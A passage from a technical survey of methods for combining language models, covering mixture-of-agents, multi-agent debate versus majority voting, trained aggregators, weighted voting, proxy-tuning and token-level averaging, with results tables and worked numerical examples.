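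| Candidate answers in the prompt | Weaker models | Stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| One | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| The same one three times | 38.8% | 58.7% |
| One from each of three models | 41.5% | 62.0% |

The aggregator scored lower with three weak answers than with none. With strong candidates it gained 15.5 points, but a single strong answer accounted for more than half of that gain. The stronger models also had more room to reason, so the two columns differ in more than the choice of models. Because the baseline is the aggregator alone, the table doesn't establish whether the group did better than its strongest candidate.

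These results favour sampling the strongest model when it has a clear lead and the developer knows which one it is. Mixing models makes more sense when they are similar in quality, or when different kinds of request arrive unlabelled.

### Debate

In multi-agent debate, models revise their answers after reading each other's. Yilun Du and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023, using several copies of one model. In the version Choi and colleagues studied, a majority vote after the last round decides the answer. N models with T rounds of revision make N × (T + 1) calls, so five models with two rounds make 15.

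To separate the benefit of the discussion from that of the final vote, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks and compared the vote after debate with a vote on the initial answers. The table gives average accuracy for the version of debate in which every model sees all the others' answers.

| Method | Calls | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 72.0% | 62.0% |
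| Debate, two rounds | 15 | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 30 | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 5 | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting scored higher than debate with both models at a third of the cost or less, and longer debates did worse than short ones. The averages for Qwen exaggerate the difference, which comes entirely from a simple arithmetic test where voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still leads when the arithmetic test is excluded. Debate therefore seems to have added nothing for Qwen on most tasks and to have lowered Llama's scores somewhat.

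Choi and colleagues explain this with a mathematical model in which each debater holds a count for every possible answer and chooses an answer with probability proportional to its count. After each round, the debater adds the others' answers to its counts. Suppose every debater starts with a count of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. It then receives five answers, on average three correct and two wrong. Its expected counts become 9 and 6, so its expected accuracy is still 60%. Individual debates may move towards or away from the correct answer, but expected accuracy stays the same, which makes the process a martingale. The vote at the end still helps, for the reasons given above, but no more than a vote before the debate would.

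Debate can therefore help only if something pushes it towards correct answers. When Choi and colleagues froze every correct answer as soon as it appeared, accuracy rose well above voting's, but this requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical version encouraged debaters to keep or adopt the majority's answer. It raised the average accuracy of the two-round Qwen debate to about 76.3%, still slightly below the plain vote.

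### Replies in defence of debate

The proof treats debaters as if they only counted each other's answers. This leaves out models that read an argument and notice a mistake in it, and most defences of debate start from that omission. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses Choi and colleagues' theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues, which gives conditions under which debate does better than a majority vote. The two theorems rest on different assumptions, so they do not contradict each other.

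Other researchers have looked for ways to make debate favour the correct answer. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proposes starting with more varied answers, which raises the initial chance of success, and giving more weight to confident debaters. The second change shifts the expected result towards the correct answer as long as confident answers are more often correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) argues that training models for debate has a similar effect, because they learn to criticise answers in ways that favour the correct one.

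Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed experimental reply in *When Debate Helps*. They argue that debate needs at least one model to propose the correct answer, and the others to be able to recognise it when the majority is wrong. To test the second condition, they took questions that had received both correct and wrong initial answers, and showed a model another debater's reasoning with all the stated answers removed. Correct reasoning moved the model towards the correct answer more than wrong reasoning of the same length did. The models were therefore responding to the content of the arguments, an effect that the martingale model leaves out.

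Zhao and colleagues also compared ordinary debate among four copies of a model with a vote over 20 samples, which they treat as an equal budget. Debate scored higher on average with both models they tested, 74.8% to 71.6% with Qwen3-4B and 60.1% to 58.2% with OLMo 3 7B. As in Choi and colleagues' results, much of the difference comes from one test, a set of 60 questions about morality on which Qwen3-4B scored 50% with debate and 30% with voting. Across the other seven tests, debate with Qwen3-4B led by an average of only 0.8 points.

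Debate also loses many of the correct answers it starts with. In one of the tests with Qwen3-4B, at least one of four varied copies was right at the start on 84.0% of questions, while a vote on the initial answers scored 72.3%. After five rounds of debate, the copies had nearly all converged, and both the score and the share of questions with at least one correct answer were 76.3%. Debate had therefore gained only 4 of the roughly 12 points available. Zhao and colleagues say that their results do not show debate to be better than voting in general. For accuracy on questions with short answers, a plain vote is the sensible default unless debate has been shown to beat it on the task in question.

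### Training a model to aggregate

The aggregators in MoA follow a prompt and have no special training. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an aggregator, AggLM. It reviews eight solutions to a problem and then writes its own, so answering one question takes nine model calls.

The training data came from Qwen3-1.7B, which generated 128 solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems. These solutions were divided into sets of eight. The aggregator started as a copy of the same model and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. If the majority answer is right in most sets, the aggregator gets little practice at recovering a correct minority answer, but if the majority is always wrong, rewards are too rare to learn from. Training worked best with all the hard sets, where the majority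 was wrong, and a moderate number of easy ones.

On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the small model answered 35.7% of problems correctly with a single attempt. The methods for combining eight attempts scored as follows.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest score from a reward model with 72 billion parameters | 40.4% |
| Same aggregator without training | 44.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.9% |
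| AggLM | 50.0% |
| At least one of the eight attempts correct | 61.4% |

The untrained aggregator did slightly worse than a vote, so the extra call was worthwhile only with training. AggLM helped most when the attempts disagreed widely, and did about as well as voting when most of them agreed. It also beat voting on solutions from the larger Qwen3-8B, though by only one point on AIME 2025 (79.7% against 78.7%). All the tests were in mathematics, where a program can check the answer to provide the reward. Training an aggregator for essays or advice would need some other measure of quality.

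A trained aggregator can also control how many models the system uses. Tekin and Liu built one for questions about images. After reading a model's answer and reasoning, it either gets another model's answer or writes the final reply. They report accuracy up to 3% higher than five other methods for combining models, at an eighth of the inference cost.

The methods described so far compare as follows, using the main set-up from each paper.

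| Method | What the last step receives | What the user gets | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Five short answers | The most common answer | 5 |
| AggLM | Eight solutions | A new solution | 9 |
| LLM-Blender | The best three of 11 replies | A new reply | 12, plus up to 110 comparisons |
| Mixture-of-Agents | Six rewritten replies | A new reply | 13 |
| Debate, two rounds | Five revised answers | The most common answer | 15 |

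### Giving better models more weight

A plain vote counts all models equally, so two weaker models can outvote a stronger one and lower accuracy. Weighting the votes can prevent this. For independent voters choosing between two answers, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p is the logarithm of p / (1 − p). In the example with models at 80%, 60% and 60%, the weights are 1.39, 0.41 and 0.41. The two weaker models can no longer outvote the strong one, so accuracy returns to 80%, the same as using the strong model alone. Four models at 60% could still outvote it if they all agreed.

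Real systems have to estimate the weights, and a model's accuracy varies with the subject. Mehrabi and colleagues' message-passing method accounts for this in multiple-choice questions. Each model runs once and gives a probability for every option. If the models agree, the system combines their probabilities immediately. If they disagree, it adjusts each model's probabilities towards those of the others over several rounds, without calling the models again. A model has more influence if it has been accurate in the subject, if its confidence has matched its accuracy, and if its first choice is much more probable than its second.

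To protect the most reliable model, the method limits how far the others can move it. In simplified form, the share of the adjustment that model i accepts is

1 − Eᵢcᵢ / Σ Eⱼcⱼ,

where c is the model's confidence on this question and E is its accuracy in the subject divided by its error rate. With equal confidence, the models at 80%, 60% and 60% have E values of 4, 1.5 and 1.5. The strong model therefore accepts 43% of the adjustment and each weaker one 79%. Every round starts again from the model's original probabilities, so repeated rounds cannot push it further and further away.

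Mehrabi and colleagues tested the method with a pool of small specialist models. On MMLU, the best single model scored 77.6%, a majority vote 73.5% and message passing 79.8%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote scored 37.3%, using the model with the best record for each question scored 40.6%, and the full method scored 43.6%. Choosing models by their record therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over voting. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method used three model calls and about 360 tokens per question, compared with 19 calls and 56,000 tokens for MoA.

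In these tests, Self-MoA beat MoA on all four benchmarks, as Li and colleagues would expect, but message passing between different models beat both. Mixing models may therefore work better than MoA's results suggest, because MoA's aggregator has no record of which models are reliable.

Other schemes base their weights on the models' discussion. *HCP-MAD* (2026) gives some voters extra weight after a debate. It scored 54.0% on GPQA, compared with 52.5% for a simple majority vote. *Minority Sentinel* uses both the debate and the final votes to decide when to overrule the majority.

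Message passing has stricter requirements than voting. It needs the probability of every option, which many closed models do not provide, and a record of each model's accuracy by subject. It also needs a fixed list of options, so it cannot yet combine open-ended replies.

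## Proxy-tuning a large model with two small ones

Proxy-tuning combines models while the system is choosing each token, whereas voting and fusing combine complete answers. A large untuned model supplies most of the knowledge, and two copies of a small model, one tuned and one untuned, shift its choices in the direction of the tuning. The developer only has to tune the small model or download one already tuned.

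### The equation

At each step, the system computes a new logit for each token w:

s(w) = b(w) + α × (e(w) − a(w)),

where b is the logit from the large base model, e is the logit from the expert (the small tuned model), a is the logit from the anti-expert (the small untuned model), and α (alpha) sets the strength of the steering. The softmax then turns the new logits into probabilities as usual, and all three models continue from the chosen token.

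The table works through one step with a vocabulary of three tokens and α = 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base logit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Expert logit | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Anti-expert logit | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Expert minus anti-expert | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| New logit | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Probability before steering | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Probability after steering | 11% | 84% | 4% |

Tuning raised the small model's logit for token 2 by 2 points and lowered its logit for token 1 by 1 point. The system makes the same changes to the large model's logits, so token 2 overtakes token 1.

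Subtracting the anti-expert's logits cancels out the small model's predictions from before tuning, so only the effect of tuning carries over to the large model. If both small models had given the logits 0.5, 2.5 and 0, the difference would have been zero and the large model would still have ranked token 1 highest, even though both small models ranked token 2 highest. If the system only added the expert's logits, the small model's factual mistakes would carry over as well.

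The same rule in terms of probabilities is

P(w) ∝ P_base(w) × (P_expert(w) / P_anti(w))^α,

where ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. In the example, tuning made token 2 about 3.6 times as probable in the small model (82% against 23%), so its probability in the large model is multiplied by 3.6 before scaling.

With α = 1, we can also group the terms as e + (b − a), which starts from the small tuned model and adds the difference that larger-scale pretraining makes. The result is the same, but this grouping suggests the small tuned model as the baseline instead of the large untuned one, and the small tuned model is usually much harder to beat.

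### Earlier versions of the idea

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) introduced the equation in *DExperts* to stop GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, from producing toxic text. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments to make the expert, and another on about 160,000 toxic comments to make the anti-expert. They gave the system 10,000 harmless prompts and generated 25 continuations of each. Without steering, 52.0% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. With α = 2, the figure fell to 12.8%. It was 46.4% when they used the non-toxic expert alone, so most of the benefit came from the contrast between the two tuned models. Even an expert and anti-expert trained on the equivalent of only about 650 comments greatly reduced toxicity.

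DExperts could also control whether text was positive or negative in tone. Starting from neutral prompts, GPT-2 wrote positive continuations 50% of the time. Steering raised this to 94%, and reversing the sign of α lowered it to 4%. The same equation applies whatever the small models have learned, so an unsafe expert would steer the large model towards unsafe replies.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) uses no tuned model. It subtracts the log probabilities of a small model from those of a large one in the same family, because small models are more likely to repeat themselves and drift off topic. Human raters judged the resulting text more coherent than ordinarily sampled text 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

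The raw difference can be misleading for very improbable tokens. In one of the paper's examples, the large model gave the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small model gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. Both probabilities are negligible, but the ratio between them was so large that the token scored higher than every sensible word. Contrastive decoding therefore keeps only tokens that are at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top choice. DExperts similarly discards the base model's unlikely tokens before adding the difference.

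Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used the same combination of models as proxy-tuning, a large base model with a small tuned model and its untuned counterpart, in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*. They call the method emulated fine-tuning, and used it partly to find out which abilities come from pretraining and which from tuning. In their example, the question is where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours places as answers but can't identify the right one. The large base model favours the right place over other places, but might give his year of birth instead. Adding the difference between the two small models' predictions makes places more likely than years, and the large model's predictions then determine which place is chosen.

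Mitchell and colleagues tested the method in both directions with three families of models, using 256 conversational prompts and 256 factual questions. Adding the effect of small-scale tuning to a large base model mainly improved factual accuracy, and gave nearly 70% of the gain from replacing the small tuned model with a large tuned one. Adding the effect of large-scale tuning to a small base model improved helpfulness more. They used GPT-4 to rate both qualities. When people checked 100 replies for factual errors, their judgements matched GPT-4's on only 61%, although the researchers thought GPT-4 was right in most of the disagreements they examined.

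Mitchell and colleagues also tested filtering out improbable tokens. The mildest setting reduced factual errors from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, but two stricter settings raised them to about 0.35. The unfiltered equation was therefore reasonably stable in that test.

### Why it can work

It is not obvious that a change learned by a small model should suit a larger one. Mitchell and colleagues justify it with a result from reinforcement learning. Suppose that tuning maximises a reward r(x, y) for giving reply y to prompt x, minus a penalty for drifting from the untuned model. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best possible tuned model is then

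P_tuned(y|x) = P_untuned(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all replies to x add up to one. Dividing by P_untuned and taking logarithms gives

log (P_tuned(y|x) / P_untuned(y|x)) = r(x, y) / β − log Z(x).

The left side is the difference between the small pair's log probabilities for the reply. The right side is the reward divided by β, shifted by a constant that is the same for every reply to the prompt. The reward can therefore be recovered from the small pair, up to that constant. To tune the large model for the same reward with the same penalty, the system multiplies the large model's probability for each reply by the ratio of the small pair's probabilities for that reply, then scales the results to add up to one, which cancels the constant.

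It also follows that raising the ratio to the power α has the same effect as dividing the penalty β by α. Setting α = 2 therefore imitates tuning with half the penalty for drift, and setting α = 0.5 imitates tuning with double the penalty.

The argument covers any tuned model, because every such model is optimal for some reward. This generality weakens the conclusion, because the large model inherits the reward implied by the small model's actual behaviour, which may differ from the one its developers intended. If the small model learned something incorrectly during tuning, the ratio includes that error.

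### Exact for replies, approximate for tokens

The derivation applies to whole replies. Following it exactly would require weighing every possible reply, and there are far too many. Proxy-tuning instead applies the ratio to one token at a time, scaling the probabilities at every step. The results can differ because the value of an early token depends on how the model can continue the reply.

Suppose a solution can begin with method A or method B, and all three models choose A half the time. After A, the small untuned model finishes correctly 20% of the time, while the small tuned model and the large base model each do so 80% of the time. After B, tuning makes no difference.

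Correct replies that use A therefore have a ratio of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, incorrect ones have a ratio of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and replies that use B have a ratio of 1. Under the exact rule, the large model's weight for A is

0.5 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 1.625,

and its weight for B is 0.5. It should choose A in 1.625 / 2.125 = 76% of its replies. Token by token, however, the small pair shows no difference at the first step, since both copies choose A half the time. The large model goes on choosing A only 50% of the time.

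For the small untuned model, A has an average ratio of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1, the same as B, so tuning correctly gives the small model no added preference for A. The large model is much better at finishing A, but the small pair's first-token probabilities cannot reflect that. The approximation is therefore likely to be worst on long problems where the large model could succeed with a strategy that is too difficult for the small one.

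### The 2024 experiments

Liu and colleagues named proxy-tuning in 2024 and were the first to test it widely on standard benchmarks. In their main experiments, they steered the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base models, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the expert and the 7-billion-parameter base model as the anti-expert. They left α at 1.

The table shows the results for the 70-billion-parameter model. AlpacaFarm contains open-ended instructions, and its score is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's reply to one from an older OpenAI model. GSM is GSM8K, the school mathematics test. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many designed to invite common misconceptions. The model either picks from multiple-choice options or writes a free-form answer, which must be both true and informative. The last column divides the improvement from proxy-tuning by the improvement from tuning the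 large model directly.

| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm, wins | 3.7% | 82.5% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 97% |
| GSM, correct | 9.6% | 23.0% | 32.0% | 51.8% | 53% |
| ToxiGen, toxic replies | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3% | 55.9% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, free-form | 53.9% | 81.3% | 85.1% | 79.6% | 121% |

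The paper's best-known result is that proxy-tuning closed 88% of the gap on average, although the scores in the table give about 87%. Proxy-tuning reproduced nearly all the benefit of direct tuning on instruction-following and toxicity, but only about half on mathematics.

The baseline also inflates the headline figure. An untuned model does very badly on AlpacaFarm and ToxiGen because it rarely answers as an assistant would. The 7B chat model does, and by the same measure it closes about 76% of the gap on its own. If the gap is measured from the 7B chat model instead, proxy-tuning closes 70% of it on AlpacaFarm, 31% on GSM and 27% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA. Proxy-tuning still did better than the small model on every test where there was room to improve.

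On free-form TruthfulQA, the proxy-tuned model's answers were true 92.3% of the time, compared with 85.8% for the directly tuned model, and were only slightly less informative. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning may damage some of a model's knowledge, while proxy-tuning leaves it intact. This may be part of the explanation, but the 7B chat model was also tuned directly and still beat the 70B chat model on this test, so the larger chat model may simply have been weak on these questions.

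Two further experiments used more specialised experts. For code, the expert was CodeLlama-7B-Python, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained further on programming. For trivia and mathematics, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B model on each task. The table again gives the results for the 70B model. The code scores estimate how often at least one of ten attempts works.

| Test | 70B base | 7B expert alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B tuned directly |
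|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodexEval (Python functions) | 62.0% | 68.9% | 70.7% | 89.2% |
| DS-1000 (data science code) | 43.9% | 53.6% | 50.6% | 67.6% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 45.2% | 55.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| GSM, after task training | 9.6% | 40.6% | 53.9% | 67.9% |

On code, the large model added very little. The proxy-tuned model beat the 7B expert by 1.8 points on one test and scored 3 points lower on the other, while direct tuning scored far higher on both. Liu and colleagues think larger-scale general pretraining adds little to a model that is already specialised. On trivia, where a larger model's additional knowledge helps, proxy-tuning nearly matched direct tuning.

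The mathematics expert had also learned the unusual format of ending each solution with four hash symbols and the answer. At least 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' solutions followed this format, though the base models had never been trained to use it. The small pair can therefore make the large model generate tokens it otherwise almost never would.

### Which tokens change

Most tokens in a proxy-tuned reply are ones the base model would have chosen anyway. Liu and colleagues compared the most likely token before and after steering at each position in the 13B model's replies. Steering changed 13.5% of tokens on GSM, 17.3% on AlpacaFarm, 18.0% on TruthfulQA and 24.6% on ToxiGen.

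The changes were most frequent at the start of a reply, which suggests the shortcut of steering only the opening and then letting the large base model continue alone. This had limited success because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly once the steering stopped.

In mathematics, steering had more effect on the reasoning than on the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues split each equation at the equals sign. Steering raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side, which sets out the calculation, and 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct.

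On TruthfulQA, the words that gained most were typical of a careful assistant, such as "There" in "There is no scientific" and "common" in "is a common myth". These results fit the view that instruction tuning mostly changes how a model responds and adds little to what it knows. They also help explain why a small model can provide the tuning, since it can learn when to challenge a false premise without knowing every fact needed to do so.

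### Small reasoning models steering larger ones

More recent experiments test whether the method can transfer reasoning, which requires a model to plan, check its work and correct mistakes over thousands of tokens. In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) first measured how much reasoning training changes a model's choices. They took 50 mathematical solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning and fed them to its base model one token at a time. The base model's first choice matched the next token 95% of the time. Most of the differences occurred where the trained model checked a result, tried another approach or went back to fix an error.

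If reasoning training changes so few tokens, a small model might learn the same changes. Ouyang and colleagues used small Qwen2.5 models, before and after reinforcement learning, to steer the 32B base model on six sets of mathematics problems. The base model alone averaged 45.3%, and a 32B model trained directly with reinforcement learning averaged 58.8%.

| Small reasoning model | Average score alone | 32B base steered by the small pair | Share of gap closed |
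|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Not reported | 49.3% | 30% |
| 7 billion | 50.9% | 53.7% | 62% |
| 14 billion | 53.5% | 56.2% | 81% |

Steering the large model beat using the small reasoning model alone by only about 2.7 points in the two cases where both scores are available. The 14B reasoning model by itself did about as well as the 32B model steered by the 7B pair. The 1.5B pair was at a disadvantage because it had to use a different prompt from the one it was trained with.

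With the 14B pair, steering fell furthest short of direct training on the hardest problems. On AIME 2024, steering raised the large model's score from 3.3% to 18.3%, while direct training raised it to 27.6%. Steering therefore closed 62% of the gap, compared with at least 74% on each of the other five tests. Using all three small pairs at once scored around 75.6% on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, compared with 80.7% for the 14B pair alone. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the pairs had all learned much the same behaviour, in which case averaging in the weaker ones would only dilute the effect of the best one.

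The method also worked with Llama 3.1. An 8B pair raised the 70B base model's score from 56.1% to 82.2% on GSM8K and from 26.2% to 33.1% on MATH500. But the small model's training included problems from these two collections, and the gains on the other four tests were all below 5 points.

Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) tried a much smaller helper model in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*. Their method, ThinkLogit, steers Qwen2.5-32B with a 1.5B model that was trained to reason on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The next table gives average scores across six mathematics, science and coding tests.

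| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.5B reasoning model alone | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B alone | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B with ThinkLogit | 42.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on 800,000 reasoning examples | 60.2% |

This is better evidence for collaboration than the Llama 2 results, because the combination beat both the large model and the small reasoning model on all six tests. The small model was better at AIME, and the large one at science and coding. But fine-tuning the large model on just 1,000 examples improved it more than twice as much as combining it with the small one did.

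Longer replies do not explain the gain. Zhang and colleagues also tried inserting the word "Wait" whenever the large model was about to stop and, separately, giving it an example of long reasoning to imitate. Both methods produced longer replies, but these were generally less accurate than ThinkLogit's and sometimes less accurate than the large model's usual replies.

Replacing the 1.5B reasoning model with a stronger 7B one raised the score on AIME 2024 from 22.5% to 35.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not give the 7B model's score on its own, so it is unclear how much the 32B model contributed.

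They also trained the 1.5B model specifically to act as a helper. Each training example paired a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, one from each model, and the helper learned to prefer the correct one, whichever model had produced it. This raised the average score from 42.5% to 43.5%. The training problems were all mathematical, and the coding score fell by 1.7 points.

Steering helps less when the large model can already reason. When Zhang and colleagues used another pair of 1.5B models to add the effect of reinforcement learning to a 32B reasoning model, its score rose from 45.8% to 47.5% on AIME 2024 and from 35.0% to 37.9% on AIME 2025. This case is more relevant today because the strongest models have had extensive reasoning training.

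Other recent results are mixed. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025), a pair of 1B models from a different family steered Llama 3.1 8B, after a conversion that got around their different vocabularies. The combination consistently beat both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. But *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025) used proxy-tuning as a baseline for another method, and in one comparison proxy-tuning did worse than an ordinary aligned model on seven of nine tasks. On TruthfulQA it scored 2.8, compared with 29.0 for the aligned model.

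Researchers have also adapted the equation to other kinds of model. *ProxyThinker* (2025) applies it to models that answer questions about images, with a small visual reasoning model as the expert. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) applies it to flow models, which refine a whole output over many steps instead of writing tokens. At each step, the difference between the two small models adjusts the direction in which the large model changes the output.

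### Choosing the strength

The operator can change α at any time without retraining. In the worked example, α = 0.5 would give token 2 a probability of 57%, and α = 2 would give it 99%.

Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA. Answers became consistently more truthful as α rose, but they were most informative at α = 0.4. The researchers think a little tuning helps the model address the question, while too much makes it decline to answer. The best α therefore depended on how much the operator cared about each quality.

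For reasoning, values around 1 have worked well. Zhang and colleagues tried five values from 0.5 to 1.5 on one mathematics test and got the best results at 1.0. Ouyang and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH500 stayed reasonably high from 0.3 to 1.5.

A fixed α can still be too strong at some points in a long solution. Zhang and colleagues describe cases where the steering made the large model continue after it had stopped producing new ideas, so it repeated the same derivations until it reached the length limit. In another case, the model correctly identified a game position as winning, listed it as losing shortly afterwards, and missed the pattern it needed. In an earlier version of the paper, also titled *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), they noted that steering at every step can make the output repetitive. They suggest lowering α automatically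 when the text starts to repeat, but have not tested this.

The same α can also have different effects on different models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) found that, in the Qwen2.5 family, the gap between a model's highest logit and its 16th highest was 14.0 in the 0.5B model and 20.9 in the 7B model. Adding 2 points to a token's logit is therefore less likely to change the larger model's first choice. The paper mixed in a single teacher model's logits without subtracting an anti-expert's, but the problem should apply to proxy-tuning too. To address it, the paper tried rescaling the teacher's logits at each step to match the spread of the other model's logits.

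*Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls* (2025) describes a related method, which trains the small model on its task with the large model's influence already added to its logits, at a strength of 0.8. If the strength is too high during training, the small model relies on the large one, learns less from the examples, and can pick up the large model's errors. Results were better when the strength was similar in training and in use.

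### Steering closed models

With a closed model, proxy-tuning depends on how many logits the provider reveals. In 2021, OpenAI's API returned log probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and DExperts used them to steer a small version of GPT-3. The share of prompts that led to toxic text fell from 51.5% to 11.1%, about as low as DExperts achieved with GPT-2. For GPT-3.5, the API returned log probabilities for only the top five tokens.

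Liu and colleagues designed their GPT-3.5 test around this limit. They used multiple-choice questions, so they needed the probabilities of only four tokens (A, B, C and D). The 3,531 questions covered news from June 2022 to December 2023, after the model's training data ended. For the expert, they trained Llama 2 7B further on ten news articles retrieved for each question, which raised the small model's accuracy from 28.4% to 37.2%. Steering with the small pair raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 54.2% to 56.5%.

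The improvement was statistically significant and came from two models much weaker than GPT-3.5. But it was only 2.3 points, even though the expert had trained on articles chosen for the test questions. The API also could not continue a partly written reply, so answers were limited to one token.

Zhang and colleagues point to the logit bias option in OpenAI's API as another possible route. A developer could send the difference between the two small models' logits as the bias, without seeing the large model's logits. This would take a separate request for every token, and the API would have to accept partly written replies. Their experiments and those of Ouyang and colleagues used only open-weight models, so the evidence that proxy-tuning can improve long replies comes entirely from such models.

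## Averaging or alternating models token by token

Proxy-tuning gives each model a fixed role: a large model supplies most of the knowledge, and a pair of small models supplies a correction. If each model could write the reply by itself, the system can combine them more simply, by averaging their predictions for each token or by letting different models write different tokens.

### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

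Suppose only two tokens are possible, "yes" and "no". One model gives "yes" a probability of 99% and the other gives it 30%. Averaging the probabilities gives 64.5%, but averaging the logits gives about 87%. In each model, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no" equals the logarithm of the odds, which is ln(0.99 / 0.01) = 4.60 for the first model and ln(0.30 / 0.70) = −0.85 for the second. The average of these differences is 1.87, which the softmax turns into the 87%.

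Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give the general rules. If model i has weight βᵢ and the weights add up to one, averaging probabilities gives

P(w) = Σ βᵢPᵢ(w),

and averaging logits gives

P(w) ∝ Π Pᵢ(w)^βᵢ.

Averaging logits therefore amounts to multiplying probabilities, so a value near zero from one model pulls the result towards zero whatever the others predict. In the example, the confident model gives "no" 1% and the other model gives it 70%. Averaging the probabilities gives "no" 35.5%, and the result could not fall below 35% however low the confident model's figure was. Averaging the logits gives 13%. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) has a more extreme case, in which one forecast is 0.1% and the other is 50%. Averaging the logits gives about 3%, while averaging the probabilities would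 give 25%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this as taking experts seriously when they assign low probabilities. This helps if the model that gives a token a low probability has good grounds for ruling it out, and does harm if that model is wrong.

The next example has three possible tokens and two models that agree on the best one.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
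| Model A | 20% | 79% | 1% |
| Model B | 1% | 79% | 20% |
| Average of probabilities | 10.5% | 79% | 10.5% |
| Average of logits | 5% | 90% | 5% |

Each model gives the other's second choice a probability near zero, so averaging the logits makes token 2 more probable than it was under either model. Lee and colleagues study when combining models in this way benefits every member, with each member scoring an outcome by the log probability it gives that outcome. They prove that averaging probabilities can never raise one member's expected score without lowering another's, but that averaging logits can raise every member's if there are at least three possible outcomes, as it does here. The result concerns agreement between models and does not show that the text will be better.

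Direct comparisons of the two rules are scarce. *Information from coincidences* (2026) tested them with GPT-2 on five small next-token tasks, combining the model's predictions for three wordings of the same prompt rather than predictions from three models. Each rule did better on two tasks, and the results on the fifth were too similar to separate them. Averaging probabilities did better at naming capital cities, where the model gave the right answer much more probability under one wording than under the others. In Feng and colleagues' *MoCo* comparison of 26 methods, logit averaging scored poorly.

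### Picking a model at random

Averaging normally means running every model for every token. Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Ensembling from the Perspective of Mixture Models*, proved that this is unnecessary when the system averages probabilities and samples a token from the result. Instead, it can pick one model at random, with odds equal to the weights, and sample from that model alone. In the yes-or-no example, the chance of "yes" is then

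0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 64.5%,

exactly the same as the average. This is true at every step, so complete replies also have the same probabilities under both procedures. Averaging probabilities is therefore the simplest form of token-level switching, in which the choice of model ignores the text.

A model picked after a gap must first process the tokens that other models wrote in the meantime. Fu and colleagues leave this step until the model is next picked. Reading several tokens at once takes about as long as generating one, so the delay is small. Random switching ran 1.78 to 2.68 times as fast as running all the models in turn. Running the models in parallel on separate processors helped less, because the processors had to exchange data for every token.

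The table gives accuracy for one pair of models with 7 billion parameters each. ARC is a set of school science questions, and BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) is a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Method | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat alone | 68.0% | 56.5% | 44.9% | 73.4% |
| Nous-Hermes alone | 67.1% | 58.4% | 46.7% | 73.0% |
| Averaging probabilities | 69.3% | 60.6% | 48.1% | 78.8% |
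| Random switching | 69.1% | 61.0% | 47.3% | 78.8% |

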